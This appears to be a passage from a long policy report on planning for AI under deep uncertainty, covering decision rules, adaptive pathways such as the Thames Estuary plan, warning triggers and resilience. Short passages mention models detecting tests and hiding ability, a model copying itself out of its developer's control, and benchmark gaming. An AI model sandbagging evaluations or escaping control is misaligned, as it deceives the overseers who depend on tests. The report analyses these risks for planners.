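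Approval voting avoids this by letting each member vote for every policy that is good enough. If "good enough" means an expected score of at least 45, staged preparation gets every vote, the crash programme about 63% and slow institution-building 54%. Robust satisficing works the same way, so adding a similar policy to the list can't take votes from a good one. This matters because officials can divide almost any policy into several versions.

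But counting the members requires some way of weighting them. Savage argued that anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities has an exact probability, the weighted average. For the evenly spread committee, the average is 50%, and a minister who accepted that figure could maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the members' probabilities need not be rival candidates for the one true probability. If the evidence is poor, the whole range may be the correct response to it, in which case a weight on part of the range is not the probability of anything.

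They aren't sure this reply will persuade people, and it doesn't help analysts who count the futures in which a policy meets the standard, as most studies of robust decision making do. Counting gives every future the same weight, and because exactly one future will happen, that looks very much like calling them equally likely. This problem disappears only when one policy meets the standard in every future, because then the weights make no difference. Staged preparation meets it in every future here, but the Colorado River study found many futures in which every package fell short.

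Experience can't yet settle the argument either. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that these methods are recent and that the long-term policies people use them for will take decades to play out. They also acknowledge that another voting method might work better than approval voting.

### How the list of futures and policies affects the result

If the ministry leaves 2028 off its list, slow institution-building does better than staged preparation on both remaining dates, and therefore under any reasonable decision rule. Omitting a possible future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, but without anyone having to justify that probability.

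Adding a future can also determine which policy is chosen. Suppose AI might arrive in 2027, before any policy has had time to work, and the crash programme would then score 10, staged preparation 5 and the others 0. Maximin now selects the crash programme, because it scores five points more than staged preparation in a future where every policy fails badly. Minimax regret still selects staged preparation.

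The way analysts divide up the futures can change how plans rank on average. If the ministry gives the original three dates equal weight, staged preparation averages 60 and slow institution-building 58.3. Now suppose an analyst splits 2045 into two futures, one with a left-wing government and one with a right-wing government, and every policy scores the same in both. If all four futures get equal weight, slow institution-building averages 65 and staged preparation 61.25, so their order reverses without any new information about AI.

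Critics have long used this problem to argue against equal weights. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities has the same problem. The proof needs only three options and continues work that goes back to *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951).

Option A scores 2 in one future and 1 in another, while option B scores 1 and 2. If we have no reason to think either future is more likely, A and B are equally good. Splitting the second future in two gives A scores of 2, 1, 1 and B scores of 1, 2, 2, and if the split makes no difference, they are still equally good. A third option, C, scores 2, 2, 1. These are B's scores with the first and third swapped, so C is as good as B and therefore as good as A. But C is never worse than A and is better in the second of the three futures, so C should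 be preferred to A.

A planner therefore has to accept a flaw in whichever rule they choose. With equal weights, splitting one future into two can change how the policies rank. Maximin sometimes rates a policy no better than another even though it does better in one future and equally well in the rest. Minimax regret has that flaw too, and adding a new policy can also change its ranking of the old ones.

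For example, suppose the ministry also considers a long-term research programme that scores 0 if AI arrives in 2028 or 2034 and 130 if it arrives in 2045. The largest regret of staged preparation then rises from 20 to 65, while that of slow institution-building stays at 55. Under minimax regret, the ministry now switches to slow institution-building because of the research programme, even though it rejects the programme itself, whose largest regret is 75.

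Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard to one based on regret. They add that an unavoidable catastrophe is still bad, even though the regret would be zero. Lempert and colleagues favour regret because leaders want choices that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. A minister can reasonably want that, but protecting the public from a catastrophe matters more.

### Info-gap theory

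Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, combines satisficing with a best estimate. The planner sets a standard and asks how wrong the estimate could be before the policy fails to meet it:

robustness(a) = the largest error α for which V(a, s) ≥ k in every future s within α of the estimate

Suppose the ministry's best estimate of the arrival date is 2045 and the ministry requires a score of at least 75. If scores change steadily between the listed dates and stay level after 2045, slow institution-building meets the standard for any arrival from 2034 onwards. It can tolerate an error of 11 years in the estimate, far more than any other policy, so it is the most robust choice.

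Sniedovich objects that info-gap examines only the futures around an estimate, which is probably poor under severe uncertainty. The ministry's calculation stops at 2034, so its result would be the same even if slow institution-building scored −1,000 in 2028. Sniedovich also proves that info-gap is a form of maximin applied to the region around the estimate, although Ben-Haim presented it as radically different from earlier theories and argued that it has no worst case.

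The criticism is convincing for AI arrival dates, because the estimate could easily be wrong by decades. Info-gap is more useful when the planner has good reason to trust the estimate. The ministry could use it to calculate how far the building costs of its testing centre could overrun before the centre stopped being worthwhile.

### How often the rules disagree in practice

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues compared 11 measures of robustness on three water problems. They used 72 plans for supplying water to southern Adelaide in Australia, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often the measures agreed on which of two plans was more robust.

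| Rules compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Rhine: damage | Rhine: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

The rules mostly produced similar rankings, but maximin was an exception for the Adelaide plans. Many of those plans did not meet demand in any year of the worst future, so maximin ranked them as equal, while the other rules still gave them different rankings. An AI ministry using maximin would have the same difficulty if it included a future so bad that no policy helped.

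McPhail and colleagues also found that the rules are more likely to agree when one plan consistently beats another across the futures. Policies for AI may be less consistent than water plans, because whether the crash programme or slow institution-building does better depends on the date. The ministry should therefore expect more disagreement between rules than in most of this table. Trying several rules takes little effort, and *How robust is a robust policy?* also recommends it after applying five measures to European energy policy.

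The choice of futures seems to have a less predictable effect. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) tested 4,611 pollution plans for an imaginary lake against many sets of futures. Changing the set often altered a plan's robustness score by more than 10%, but usually had little effect on how the plans ranked.

Two studies of real rivers are less reassuring. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) found that the robustness rankings of water users depended on how analysts sampled possible futures. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found that reservoir designs for Tanzania differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios they were robust to. Anna and Boris would face the same problem if each trusted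 a different set of AI futures.

The range of futures that analysts consider can also affect which type of plan does better. McPhail and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on airports in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when analysts considered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they considered a wide range.

The ministry can choose its rule partly by what it most needs to avoid. For water planning, McPhail and colleagues advise using satisficing when a city must not fail to meet a requirement, such as having enough water, and regret when the worry is building expensive works that nobody needs. The ministry has both concerns, so it could first reject any policy that falls below its minimum standard in too many futures. It could then choose among the rest by expected value if its members can agree on probabilities, and by regret if they can't.

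## Plans that change when set signals appear

Staged preparation did well under most of these rules, but its scores depended on the ministry expanding the small team at roughly the right time. The ministry therefore has to decide what it will watch, what reading it will act on, and which actions will still be possible by then. Water managers have a lot of experience with such plans.

### Adaptation pathways

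*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two existing methods for making plans that change over time. The planner first sets a clear goal, then works out when each policy would stop meeting it. The paper calls that point an adaptation tipping point and its date the policy's "sell-by date". The date depends on future conditions. A sea wall might last 40 years if the sea rises quickly and 60 if it rises slowly, and a rough range like this is enough to plan with.

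The planner next lists the policies that could take over at each tipping point and draws them like a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends where the policy stops meeting the goal, and stations mark where the planner can switch to another policy. In an example from the paper, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Actions A and D would each work for the next 100 years in every scenario. Action B would last only about five years, so a planner who chose it would then have to switch again. Action C would last 100 years in all but one scenario. A scorecard compares the costs and side effects of the nine possible routes.

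A policy fails at its tipping point, so the trigger for replacing it has to come earlier, while there is still time to build the replacement. When a trigger fires, the planner may defend the existing plan, correct it, take advantage of an opportunity, or reassess the whole plan if its main assumptions no longer hold.

The map also shows which early choices would rule out later options. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that existing policy would meet its goals for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add ten. As the sea rises, the Dutch could raise the lake so that it still drains by gravity, or keep it at its present level and install large pumps. Choosing the pumps would prevent them from storing extra water in a higher lake, so a decision about floods would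 also limit their options for droughts. The study simplified a great deal and took many of its dates from expert judgement.

The ministry can draw its own small map. Suppose one new AI model a month needs testing today, the small team can test three a month, and the full centre could test 12.

| Number of models doubles every | Small team too small after | Full centre too small after |
|---|---|---|
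| 6 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| 12 months | 19 months | 43 months |
| 24 months | 38 months | 86 months |

The centre takes 48 months to open, so the small team will be overwhelmed before then in all three cases. The ministry needs a temporary measure until it opens, such as contracts with outside testers. In two of the three cases, the centre would also be too small when it opened. It is better for the ministry to learn this now, while it can still redesign the centre around automated tests or decide to examine only the most capable models.

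### The Thames Estuary plan

One large plan of this kind has been running for 14 years, though there is no rival plan to compare it with. London relies on the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates that close across the river when a storm surge threatens the city. Its builders meant it to last until 2030, according to the engineering institution IET. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a plan for the rest of the century. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) calls the plan the first British strategy to recommend ways of managing tidal floods across a range of climate futures.

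Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options for the Thames Barrier: improve it, improve it and add flood storage, build a new one, or build a new one with locks. Locks would let boats through while the gates are shut, so the gates could close for ordinary high tides as well as storms, and the river walls upstream would not have to be raised.

The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*. It tracks sea level, the condition of the defences, wildlife habitat, and the number of people and homes at risk. The 2021 review found that sea-level rise had accelerated over the past few decades and that defences were wearing out faster. The agency then changed several dates and published them in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to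 2023*.

| Decision or task | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Upgrade defences downstream | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time needed to plan the downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Choose an option for the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Options in favour | Improve the barrier or build a new one at Long Reach | All remain open |

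The agency reopened all the options because their costs and benefits had moved closer together. It will reassess them by 2030, and the chosen one has to be working by 2070.

One threshold is especially useful because engineers can track it by counting how often the barrier closes. Brand and Haigh report that the barrier can close at most 50 times a year on average if crews are to have enough time for maintenance. Their team built a tool that estimates how often it will have to close by simulating many combinations of sea level, tides, storms and river flow.

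In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that senior officials at the agency now think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected (summarised in Greenwich Wire, 2026). The agency's plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so replacing the barrier in that period would require a decision between 2020 and 2030. Unless the agency can build faster than planned, the choice it scheduled for 2040 is either due within four years or already late.

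Cost estimates have also risen. IET gives the reported cost of a new barrier as at least £20 billion. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the whole plan up to 2100, including a replacement barrier, at £16.2 billion, which was already about 50% more than the 2012 estimate.

The reviews caught the change, and the agency publicly moved its deadlines, which it might never have done under a fixed plan for 2070. But the longer planning time for the downstream defences shows that the agency had underestimated how long its own work would take. Keeping options open also takes money and effort. The agency has to secure land for future defences, and it has intervened in planning applications near the barrier.

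A five-year review would be useless for most AI indicators. An ability that doubles every four months grows more than 32,000-fold in that time.

### How early a trigger has to fire

Suppose an indicator doubles every d months and a response takes L months from the decision until it works. The indicator will double L/d times while the ministry prepares, so the ministry has to act when the indicator is still that many doublings below the dangerous level:

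trigger = danger level × 2^(−L/d)

One possible indicator is the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Suppose the danger level is 32 hours (an illustration, not an estimate), the indicator doubles every four months and the response takes a year. The indicator doubles three times in that year, so the trigger for starting the response is 32 × 2^(−3), or 4 hours. If the doubling time drops to two months, the indicator doubles six times and the trigger falls to half an hour.

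| Response takes | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 hours | 19 hours | 24 hours |
| 12 months | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 48 months | under 0.01 seconds | 28 seconds | 17 minutes |

The bottom row applies to the testing centre. AI systems passed all three of those levels long ago, so the ministry can no longer use a trigger on this indicator to decide when to start a four-year project. It has to base that decision on the chance of being ready in time, and use triggers only for work that takes months. It can also do the slow parts of a response in advance. Drafting the rules and signing contracts now would cut a 12-month response to three months, so the ministry could wait until the indicator reaches 19 hours, instead of 4, before acting.

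The response time L has to include the time the ministry takes to notice the signal. If test results take two months to reach officials who meet twice a year, a 12-month response can take 20 months in the worst case, and the trigger drops from 4 hours to 1 hour. Monthly meetings, ten more a year, would raise the trigger to about 2.4 hours, and the ministry could wait five months longer before committing any money.

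Even a well-timed trigger can fail if progress speeds up after it fires. If the ministry acts at 4 hours, expecting a doubling every four months, and the doubling time then falls to two months, AI systems will reach 32-hour tasks in six months, when the response is only half finished. The ministry should therefore base its trigger on the fastest pace it considers plausible and treat a change of pace as another signal. Sarma and colleagues similarly want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in a trend, and think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s.

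The formula assumes steady growth, which some abilities don't show. Kolt and colleagues point out that the overall training performance of AI models improves fairly predictably, while particular skills can appear suddenly. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when earlier models had solved 2%. That is more than three and a half doublings in one step, so a ministry with a trigger at 5% or 10% would have had no warning.

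### Which signals for which policies

No single indicator can guide every area of government policy. Sarma and colleagues advise matching each policy area to the evidence that bears on it most directly.

| Policy area | Signal | What the government needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Someone demonstrates a dangerous ability | Access to unreleased models and people who can test them |
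| Research and innovation | None; support continues whatever the forecasts | Steady funding |
| Jobs and education | Measured job losses, wage changes and productivity | Money in reserve, retraining places and flexible benefits |

A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so a ministry that waits for its commercial release would act too late. Officials still have to ask whether the ability makes a practical difference, since an attacker may face other obstacles. Research programmes take years to mature, so starting and stopping them with every new forecast would waste much of the money.

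Job losses normally build up over years, which gives a government time to measure them and adjust. But Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining schemes and benefits take years of legislation and administration to set up. A government can use the signal to decide when to switch them on, provided they already exist. Even existing schemes and benefits might not be enough if AI automated a wide range of office work at once, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

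RAND's advice on how firmly to commit to a trigger is mixed. Sarma and colleagues call for explicit triggers tied to things people can observe. Besides the trigger based on multiweek software projects, they suggest revising any plan that assumes long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. But they also caution against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Experts argue about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

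The two positions are compatible if a trigger starts a review but leaves the response open. Kolt and colleagues lean toward this view. They found that prominent AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act, contain ways to change them but don't specify what information would prompt a change. They think this omission may be an advantage, because detailed rules can't anticipate every case.

But the history that makes Sarma and colleagues cautious could also support firmer commitments. If governments did little as one milestone after another passed, another review may achieve little too. The ministry could base the firmness of each commitment on its cost. A cheap and reversible step, such as borrowing five more testers, can follow automatically. For an expensive step, ministers could be required to decide within 30 days of the signal and publish their reasons, with a modest default action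 taking effect if they don't.

RAND's 50% signal may be close. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, up from under 1% in February, but this measure differs from RAND's. It covers one company, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and counts work that Claude led under human supervision. RAND's signal concerns AI research as a whole and requires AI to have "substantially automated" it, a phrase that people could interpret very differently. Claude could lead half of Anthropic's research while the share across the field was still far lower.

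Still, the pace of change matters more than the gap. If the odds that Claude led a given piece of work had kept rising as they did from February to August, Claude would have been leading half of the work by October. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining work may be harder to hand over. But a ministry that planned to start a year-long response at 50% would probably have set its trigger far too high.

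It would also rely on the company to publish the figure. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and want AI companies to measure it in a standard way that they could share. A company acting alone has reasons to hold back, including competition and fear of regulation. Outsiders can try to infer the figure, though much less reliably.

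### If-then commitments by AI companies

AI companies have had their own triggers since 2023, when Anthropic published its first safety policy of this type. In these policies, a company commits to specific protections if its models reach a specific dangerous ability. Anthropic sorts its requirements into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha praises the policies for specifying who decides and what the company must document, and for firmly committing companies to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards.

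However, each company watches mainly its own models and treats each type of danger separately. The policies lack explicit triggers and procedures for cases that fall between the categories. In Mengesha's examples, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was.

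Companies can also revise their commitments in a way that weakens them when they matter most. Mengesha notes that newer proposals allow a company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without those safeguards. This is defensible because, if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back its own may lose customers without making anyone much safer. The clause is also open and conditional, as Mengesha thinks a good commitment should be.

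But this clause lets the least careful company set the standard for the rest. Suppose four companies have such a clause and a fifth has no policy. Once the fifth releases a dangerous model without protections, the other four may drop theirs, and the public faces five unprotected models instead of one. The ministry therefore shouldn't count on voluntary safeguards in any future where companies are racing. It could make any company's use of the clause a trigger for an immediate government review of all the companies.

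### How signals fail

Advanced models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better, or show less ability, than they would in real use. If a model shows only half its true ability, and that ability doubles every four months, the trigger will fire four months late. Testers can allow for this by treating a result as the least the model can do and halving the trigger level. Tests of whether a model behaves well are harder to correct, because testers can't assume that real behaviour differs by any particular factor.

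People also game indicators, especially once money or regulation depends on them. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style in a public ranking, but released a substantially different version to the public. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. An official who saw the score rise from 2% to 25% couldn't have told how much of the increase was a real advance, although this doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

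An indicator can also stop being useful as models improve. MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so a trigger based on MMLU would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, secret question sets, and permanent funding for testers outside the AI companies. They also prefer combining several imperfect signals to relying on one. The ministry would therefore need to pay for replacement tests before the current ones stop distinguishing between models.

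Because most models are harmless, even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose ten of every 100 new models are dangerous. A quick test flags nine of those ten and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so two thirds of its alarms are false. Giving the flagged models a second, independent test of the same accuracy would cut the false alarms from 18 to about four, but would also miss about one more dangerous model.

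Mengesha warns that false alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed signals let harm build up unseen. The ministry can reduce the problem by making the first response mild, such as a two-week delay to a release when the quick test raises a flag. Companies may tolerate 18 unnecessary delays of that length but won't tolerate 18 unnecessary bans, so a ban should require the second test.

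Kolt and colleagues argue against waiting for certainty when a harm can spread quickly through connected systems, because the damage from delay tends to multiply while the burden of acting early only adds up. As an invented example, suppose extra safeguards cost 2 million a month and the damage from a fault starts at 1 million and doubles monthly. After six months, the damage would reach 64 million, compared with 12 million spent on safeguards. Kolt and colleagues would therefore let regulators tighten safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The argument is weaker for an AI system with few connections to anything else, because a regulator can wait for the full results without much risk of the harm spreading.

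Somebody may also change the trigger without announcing it. An organisation about to reach a trigger that requires burdensome action has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold was too low, and sometimes it will be right. The Environment Agency handled this well. It listed its old and new deadlines side by side and explained the changes, most of which made its own work more urgent. The ministry could do the same and add a rule that any loosening takes effect only after six months. Officials could still correct a bad trigger, but they would gain much less by loosening one that was about to be reached.

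### A registry of response plans

Even good signals won't help much if everyone responds differently. When an AI system starts causing harm, its developer, the cloud company that runs it, the grid operator and several ministries may each have a plan based on wrong assumptions about what the others will do. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to jointly contribute a threshold amount of money to avoid a catastrophe. When they were unsure what the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

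Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each plan would state the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. A public authority would compare the plans, identify gaps and overlaps, and run exercises. The scenarios could be widely available, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the sensitive details.

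In the ministry's case, the registry might show that three hospitals and the grid operator all plan to call the same emergency team of 12 computer specialists. Learning this beforehand would cost very little.

Getting companies to file honest plans is difficult. Everyone benefits from a coordinated response, but the company that pauses a model or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. A vague plan also leaves managers free to decide later and helps them bargain with regulators. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they ignored their own triggers.

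Such a bond would have to be large. If pausing a model costs a company 500 million and the authority has a 50% chance of catching the company when it ignores a trigger, a bond of less than 1 billion won't make pausing worthwhile. But a bond that large also gives the company a reason to file a trigger so high that it will probably never fire. The panel would therefore have to set the most important triggers itself, or at least reject weak ones, and companies would then try to influence the panel. Mengesha acknowledges that companies could capture the panel, and that organisations may file impressive plans they can't carry out or treat filing a plan as enough preparation.

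These problems are a reason to begin with organisations that have less to hide. A minimal registry needs scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. Mengesha thinks it could start within one country or sector and join with others later, as long as their procedures are compatible. The ministry could start with public hospitals, the grid operator and its own testers, since it can influence all of them directly. AI companies could join afterwards, perhaps as a condition of selling to the government.

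## Resilience to harms that arrive early or unannounced

A well-chosen trigger doesn't help if the harm comes before the signal. Attackers might shut down a hospital's computers with AI while every indicator still looks normal, or use an AI ability nobody thought to test. The ministry can't schedule a response to a harm it hasn't foreseen, but it can prepare the hospital to cope with losing its computers.

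### Resistance, recovery and adaptation

Resistance is the ability to keep working during a shock. Recovery is the ability to return to normal afterwards, and adaptation means changing so that the next shock does less damage.

Suppose a cyberattack would cut a hospital's capacity by 60% at once, and the hospital would then recover steadily over 20 days. The treatment it loses is:

lost treatment = ½ × initial drop × days to recover

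That comes to six full days of treatment. If staff can work on paper, the drop might be only 30%, and tested backups might halve the recovery to ten days. Either measure alone would cut the loss to three days, and both together would cut it to a day and a half. If the hospital then finds out how the attackers got in and closes that route, it has also adapted.

Prevention needs much more foresight, because the planner has to know roughly who might attack and how. Paper forms and backups help during an outage whether the cause is an AI, an ordinary criminal, a flooded server room or a bad software update. Suppose they cost 1 million a year and save 10 million in each major outage. They pay for themselves if the chance of an outage from any cause is above 10% a year. If ordinary causes alone make that chance 12%, Boris should support the spending as readily as Anna, even though he thinks dangerous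 AI is decades away.

Some forecasting is still necessary. The hospital has to know which of its services can't stop and roughly how long an outage could last, because a week's supply of paper forms is little use if the power stays off for a month.

The idea came into ecology in 1973, when C. S. Holling distinguished resilience from stability. Populations of the spruce budworm, an insect that kills Canadian fir trees, swing between outbreaks and near-disappearance. The forest is unstable, but it is resilient because it persists. Holling concluded that managers don't need precise predictions if they can design systems to absorb whatever happens. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky brought a similar argument to public policy in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts resilience with anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers. Wildavsky thought anticipation suited dangers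 that people understand well. When dangers are poorly understood, he argued, a society that tries to prevent them all spends heavily on hazards that never appear and has less left to respond to those that do.

### Resilience as the main defence

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience against the catastrophic misuse of AI. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

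They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Nonproliferation would also be brittle, because a society that depends on keeping a model secret may have no other defence if somebody leaks it.

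Narayanan and Kapoor sort their alternatives into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever happens to AI: protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and setting up practical defences such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth includes releasing models openly so that defenders everywhere can use them. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while staying ready to change course. But a government can't recall open models that people have already downloaded, so this part of the programme is less reversible than their argument requires.

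Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers justified restricting what companies can release. They answer that the speed of labour-market change and the danger of misuse rest on different arguments. Jobs change slowly because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Attackers don't face that delay, so the danger of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

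They are also less confident than before that the balance favours defenders. In the original essay, they said that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. In the reply, they still expect defenders to benefit, but accept that AI might upset the balance for a time, as happened when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They see some value in government testing before release if it gives defenders longer to prepare. But restrictions can keep a capability from spreading for "at most a few months, not years", so the urgent task is to use those months well.

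### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to look for useful measures by tracing harm through five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two stages. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the other three.

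In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff names and addresses private (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and restrict who can open sensitive files (defence). It can plant false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in learns less (remedy).

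The stages multiply:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If a country faces ten serious attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of causing 50 million in damage, it can expect to lose 100 million a year. Halving the number of attempts, their chance of success or the damage each causes would halve the loss, and halving all three would reduce it to 12.5 million. Several mediocre defences can therefore reduce losses more than one good one, although attackers will look for whichever combination of defences the country has neglected.

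Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting. A resilient society repeatedly identifies new risks, chooses responses and checks whether they worked. This approach suits AI better than a fixed list of defences, but it only works if institutions can complete the cycle before the next model arrives. British and American road deaths fell over decades as governments and manufacturers introduced speed limits, seatbelts and airbags, but societies will probably have less time to adapt to AI.

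### Resilience as national strategy

The RAND researcher Jackson thinks countries should plan for "normal AI accidents". The phrase adapts a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. If AI regularly causes such accidents, a country's success will depend on how much AI's benefits exceed the damage.

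Jackson claims that a country can lose the race to advanced AI and still gain more in total than the winner because its accidents do 5% less damage. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the winner, which starts three years earlier, suffers accident damage of 90 a year. The winner's net gain is 10 a year. The runner-up suffers damage of 85.5 and gains 14.5, so its total overtakes the winner's a little under seven years after the runner-up starts.

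This works because the costs almost cancel the benefits. If accidents cost the winner only 20 a year, the same 5% advantage would give the runner-up 81 a year against the winner's 80, and the runner-up would need 240 years to catch up. Jackson recognises that resilience matters more in the worse scenarios. The argument for using resilience as a way to gain a competitive advantage is therefore strongest for someone who already expects AI to do a great deal of damage, while others can still support resilience as insurance.

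The practical advice doesn't depend on the race. Jackson wants "firebreaks" that stop one failure from spreading. For instance, a hospital could cap the number of orders its AI purchasing agent can place in an hour, since the agent might order thousands of scanners instead of one. Power companies should keep manual controls that work without AI, even though they cost money to maintain. Data centres need ways to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else's.

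Frelinger and Mueller apply resilience to war. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy is meant for a period when the United States and its rivals each fear that the other will gain an overwhelming lead. It would give rivals less reason to attack by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and it does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it.

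Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* develops a closely related strategy in more detail. The United States would disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, protect the rest against physical and digital attack, and promise not to attack China's. Mazarr is responding to a proposal that the great powers should deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. He argues that such threats would be dangerous because neither side could reliably tell when the other had crossed the line. During the Cold War, peace depended on each side being able to survive a first strike and retaliate, which removed the temptation to strike first.

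Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would tempt a country to attack. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will find this less reassuring. Dispersing and hardening data centres may also make it harder for the owner to switch off a dangerous AI inside one of them. Jackson's selective shutdown would help, provided the owner builds it in from the start.

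### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when the most advanced models have a dangerous ability but most bad actors can't yet get it. During this period, defenders know roughly what is coming, but a defence works only if it is in place before the period ends.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between building the most advanced model and reaching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies that do it. But matching last year's best model gets cheaper every year. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A terrorist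 who wants help attacking a power grid could use any model that is good enough for the task, even if more advanced ones exist.

The gap between frontier models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a rough measure of the buffer. Raschka estimates the gap at about three months on general benchmarks. It is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two recent open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

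The latest safe time to start a defence follows directly:

latest start = date the ability first appears + buffer − lead time

| Defence takes | Three-month buffer | Six- to seven-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The day the ability appears | 3–4 months after |
| 9 months | 6 months before | 2–3 months before |
| 18 months | 15 months before | 11–12 months before |

A defence that takes nine months must therefore begin before the ability exists, on all of these estimates except the top of the institute's range for 2025, which is ten months. With ten months, a ministry that started on the day the ability appeared would have had a month to spare.

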